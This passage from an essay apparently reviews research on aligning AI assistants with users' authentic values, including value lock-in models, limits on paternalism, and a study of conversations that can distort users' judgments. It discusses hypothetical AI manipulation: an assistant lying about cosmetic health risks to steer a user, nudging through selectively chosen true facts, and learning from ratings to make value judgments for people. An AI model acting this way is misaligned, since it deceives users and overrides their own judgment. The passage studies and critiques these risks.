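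*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) explains why a better preference model can't make that decision alone. Someone who puts career before relationships makes the same choices whether from ambition or social pressure. Economists have tried to "launder" preferences by correcting for bias, or to exclude choices made under conditions such as addiction. But they must then decide what counts as full information and which conditions distort a choice. A ranking of options doesn't contain the answers, so these methods depend on outside judgments about authenticity and human flourishing. Christman's test likewise needs an outside judgment about what counts as distorted reflection.

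Edelman and colleagues recommend "thick" models, which limit what can count as a value without prescribing which values people should hold. One example is Klingefjord and colleagues' Moral Graph Elicitation. A language model interviews people about a difficult choice, such as how a chatbot should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It looks for the considerations they would attend to and excludes those that matter only as a means to something else.

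This would exclude Elena's wish to avoid her manager's disapproval, but perhaps not her belief that a woman ought to look groomed, which she may hold for its own sake. The Deferential Wife's devotion to her husband's wishes might not be excluded either. Edelman and colleagues also suggest asking whether a new value would correct an error or omission in an old one. That would give Elena grounds to revise her belief if she noticed that she never judged men's competence by their grooming.

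### Aligning AI with aspirations

Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that AI should follow the values people aspire to instead of the preferences their behaviour reveals. They cite UNICEF estimates that adults subject about 80 per cent of children aged 2 to 14 to violent "discipline" in a given month, though only about 30 per cent of adults believe a proper upbringing requires physical punishment. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that an AI that learned only from parents' behaviour could greatly overestimate how many of them believe in hitting children.

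Kazeev and Phan want developers to train AI to be competent while remaining factually accurate, honest and lawful. They call these requirements a non-negotiable floor and would let AI adapt to different cultures only if it still meets them. They reject Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal to negotiate standards because people with harmful values could use the process to legitimize those values.

The floor would stop an assistant from repeating the false claim that studying damages a woman's womb. How the floor would exclude the belief that a wife should obey her husband is less clear. Kazeev and Phan say that values about gender roles, unlike the items on their floor, have no external benchmark. Where the law gives husbands authority, requiring lawfulness doesn't exclude the belief. Rejecting it therefore takes a further moral judgment. Kazeev and Phan also let the user's goal determine what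 counts as competent help, so an assistant could meet their standard by helping a user pursue a goal she had absorbed and never examined.

### The risk of entrenching norms

Suppose an assistant recommends make-up to women starting office jobs because most women in offices wear it. They also learn from the recommendation what other people do and perhaps expect, and on Bicchieri's account, such beliefs sustain a social norm. If most women in offices wore make-up out of fear, the assistant would be strengthening a rule that few of them believed in.

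*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how personal assistants might slow changes in people's values. At each step, the assistant's record of the user's values moves a fraction λ of the way towards her current values. Her values move a fraction α of the way towards that record and a fraction w of the way towards her society's prevailing norms. If the norms change steadily, a single user's values trail them by (α + λ)/(λw) steps. With the default settings (α and λ both 0.1, w 0.05), she is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 without the assistant's influence.

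Tomašev and colleagues also ran simulations with 1,000 users. After an extreme change in norms, users whose assistants strongly influenced them stayed far from the new norms and kept using the assistants heavily. In the model, use depends on how well an assistant matches its user, even when both are far from society's norms. If norms in turn respond to what people value, assistants that keep people from adapting also slow the change in norms. Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening an assistant's influence when its user is far from prevailing norms, and updating its record of the user's values faster.

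The simulations show how such value lock-in could arise, but the strength of the assistant's influence is assumed, not measured. The model also defines a user's success as fitting prevailing norms, whether or not those norms are right. An assistant that holds a wife to her old values may harm her if her society is abandoning a rule that wives must obey, but may help her resist the rule if her society is adopting it. The proposed remedy would weaken that help just when the people around her had turned against her values.

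### The risk of overruling sincere values

A learner that discounts absorbed norms could make the opposite mistake. If its developers consider strict religion oppressive, it might set aside Naomi's Calvinism and treat her sincere statements about her faith as signs of indoctrination. The experiments on the true self suggest that the developers' approval or disapproval could influence such judgments. A widely used assistant could repeat the same mistake with millions of people.

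Kazeev and Phan also warn that a system trained to produce good outcomes may learn that lying can produce them. For instance, an assistant might exaggerate the health risks of cosmetics to free Elena from the norm. Kazeev and Phan would forbid such lies even when they benefit the user. But an assistant can also steer her without lying, by choosing which true facts to mention.

Khader's reasons for caution about paternalism also apply to an AI assistant. Even with good evidence that a norm isn't Elena's own, the assistant would not be entitled to overrule her. Kanwal and Tran (2026) suggest in *Constructive Alignment* that a system uncertain about someone's preferences should favour actions that keep her options open. An assistant could tell Elena that her new employer has no expectations about make-up and leave the decision to her. This policy is less neutral for Naomi, whose church forbids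 dancing and television, because an assistant that keeps suggesting them is siding against the church's rules.

### When asking changes the answer

An AI system gets better evidence of people's values by talking to them than by observing their choices alone, but talking to them can also change what they value. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that people partly construct their preferences while answering questions about them. For example, people are more likely to favour a medical treatment when researchers describe its survival rate instead of its mortality rate. Kanwal and Tran conclude that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation."

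Testing a value's history is especially likely to have this effect. The assistant might tell Elena that advertisers taught her to dislike her bare face, or remind her that her grandmother put on lipstick before every shift and was proud of it. Both accounts could be true, yet Elena might reject the norm after hearing one and embrace it after hearing the other. Edelman and colleagues add that after a long dialogue, a system may mistake suggestions the user merely accepted for values she already held.

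Kanwal and Tran propose several limits on a system's influence. One is that the person, looking back at the end of a period, should not be too dissatisfied with what happened during it. This resembles Frankfurt's test and has the same weakness in cases like Beth's. A second limit helps with such cases. It compares how a person's preferences develop with the system to how they would develop under some baseline, such as minimal intervention, and caps the size and speed of the difference. But Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when existing preferences reflect structural harm. If a woman's upbringing taught her to accept beatings, the cap could also preserve her acceptance of them.

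*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, lead them to value judgments that weren't authentically theirs, or lead them to act against their values. The potential for severe distortion of any one kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, but about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion.

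Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for users to adopt inauthentic value judgments, because transcripts usually don't reveal a person's authentic values. They detected no users who had actually done so, although they note that users may not notice such a change or return to report it. Some users did regret sending messages the assistant had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me."

Users rated a separate set of conversations, and those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. An AI system that learns from such ratings could therefore learn to make people's value judgments for them. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may also reflect a real desire to defer.

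A more careful learner would ask Elena why she wears make-up before offering its own explanation. It would then tell her about both the advertisers and her grandmother, and ask again some weeks later. If she gave up make-up after hearing only about the advertisers, the learner should not conclude that the norm had never been hers.
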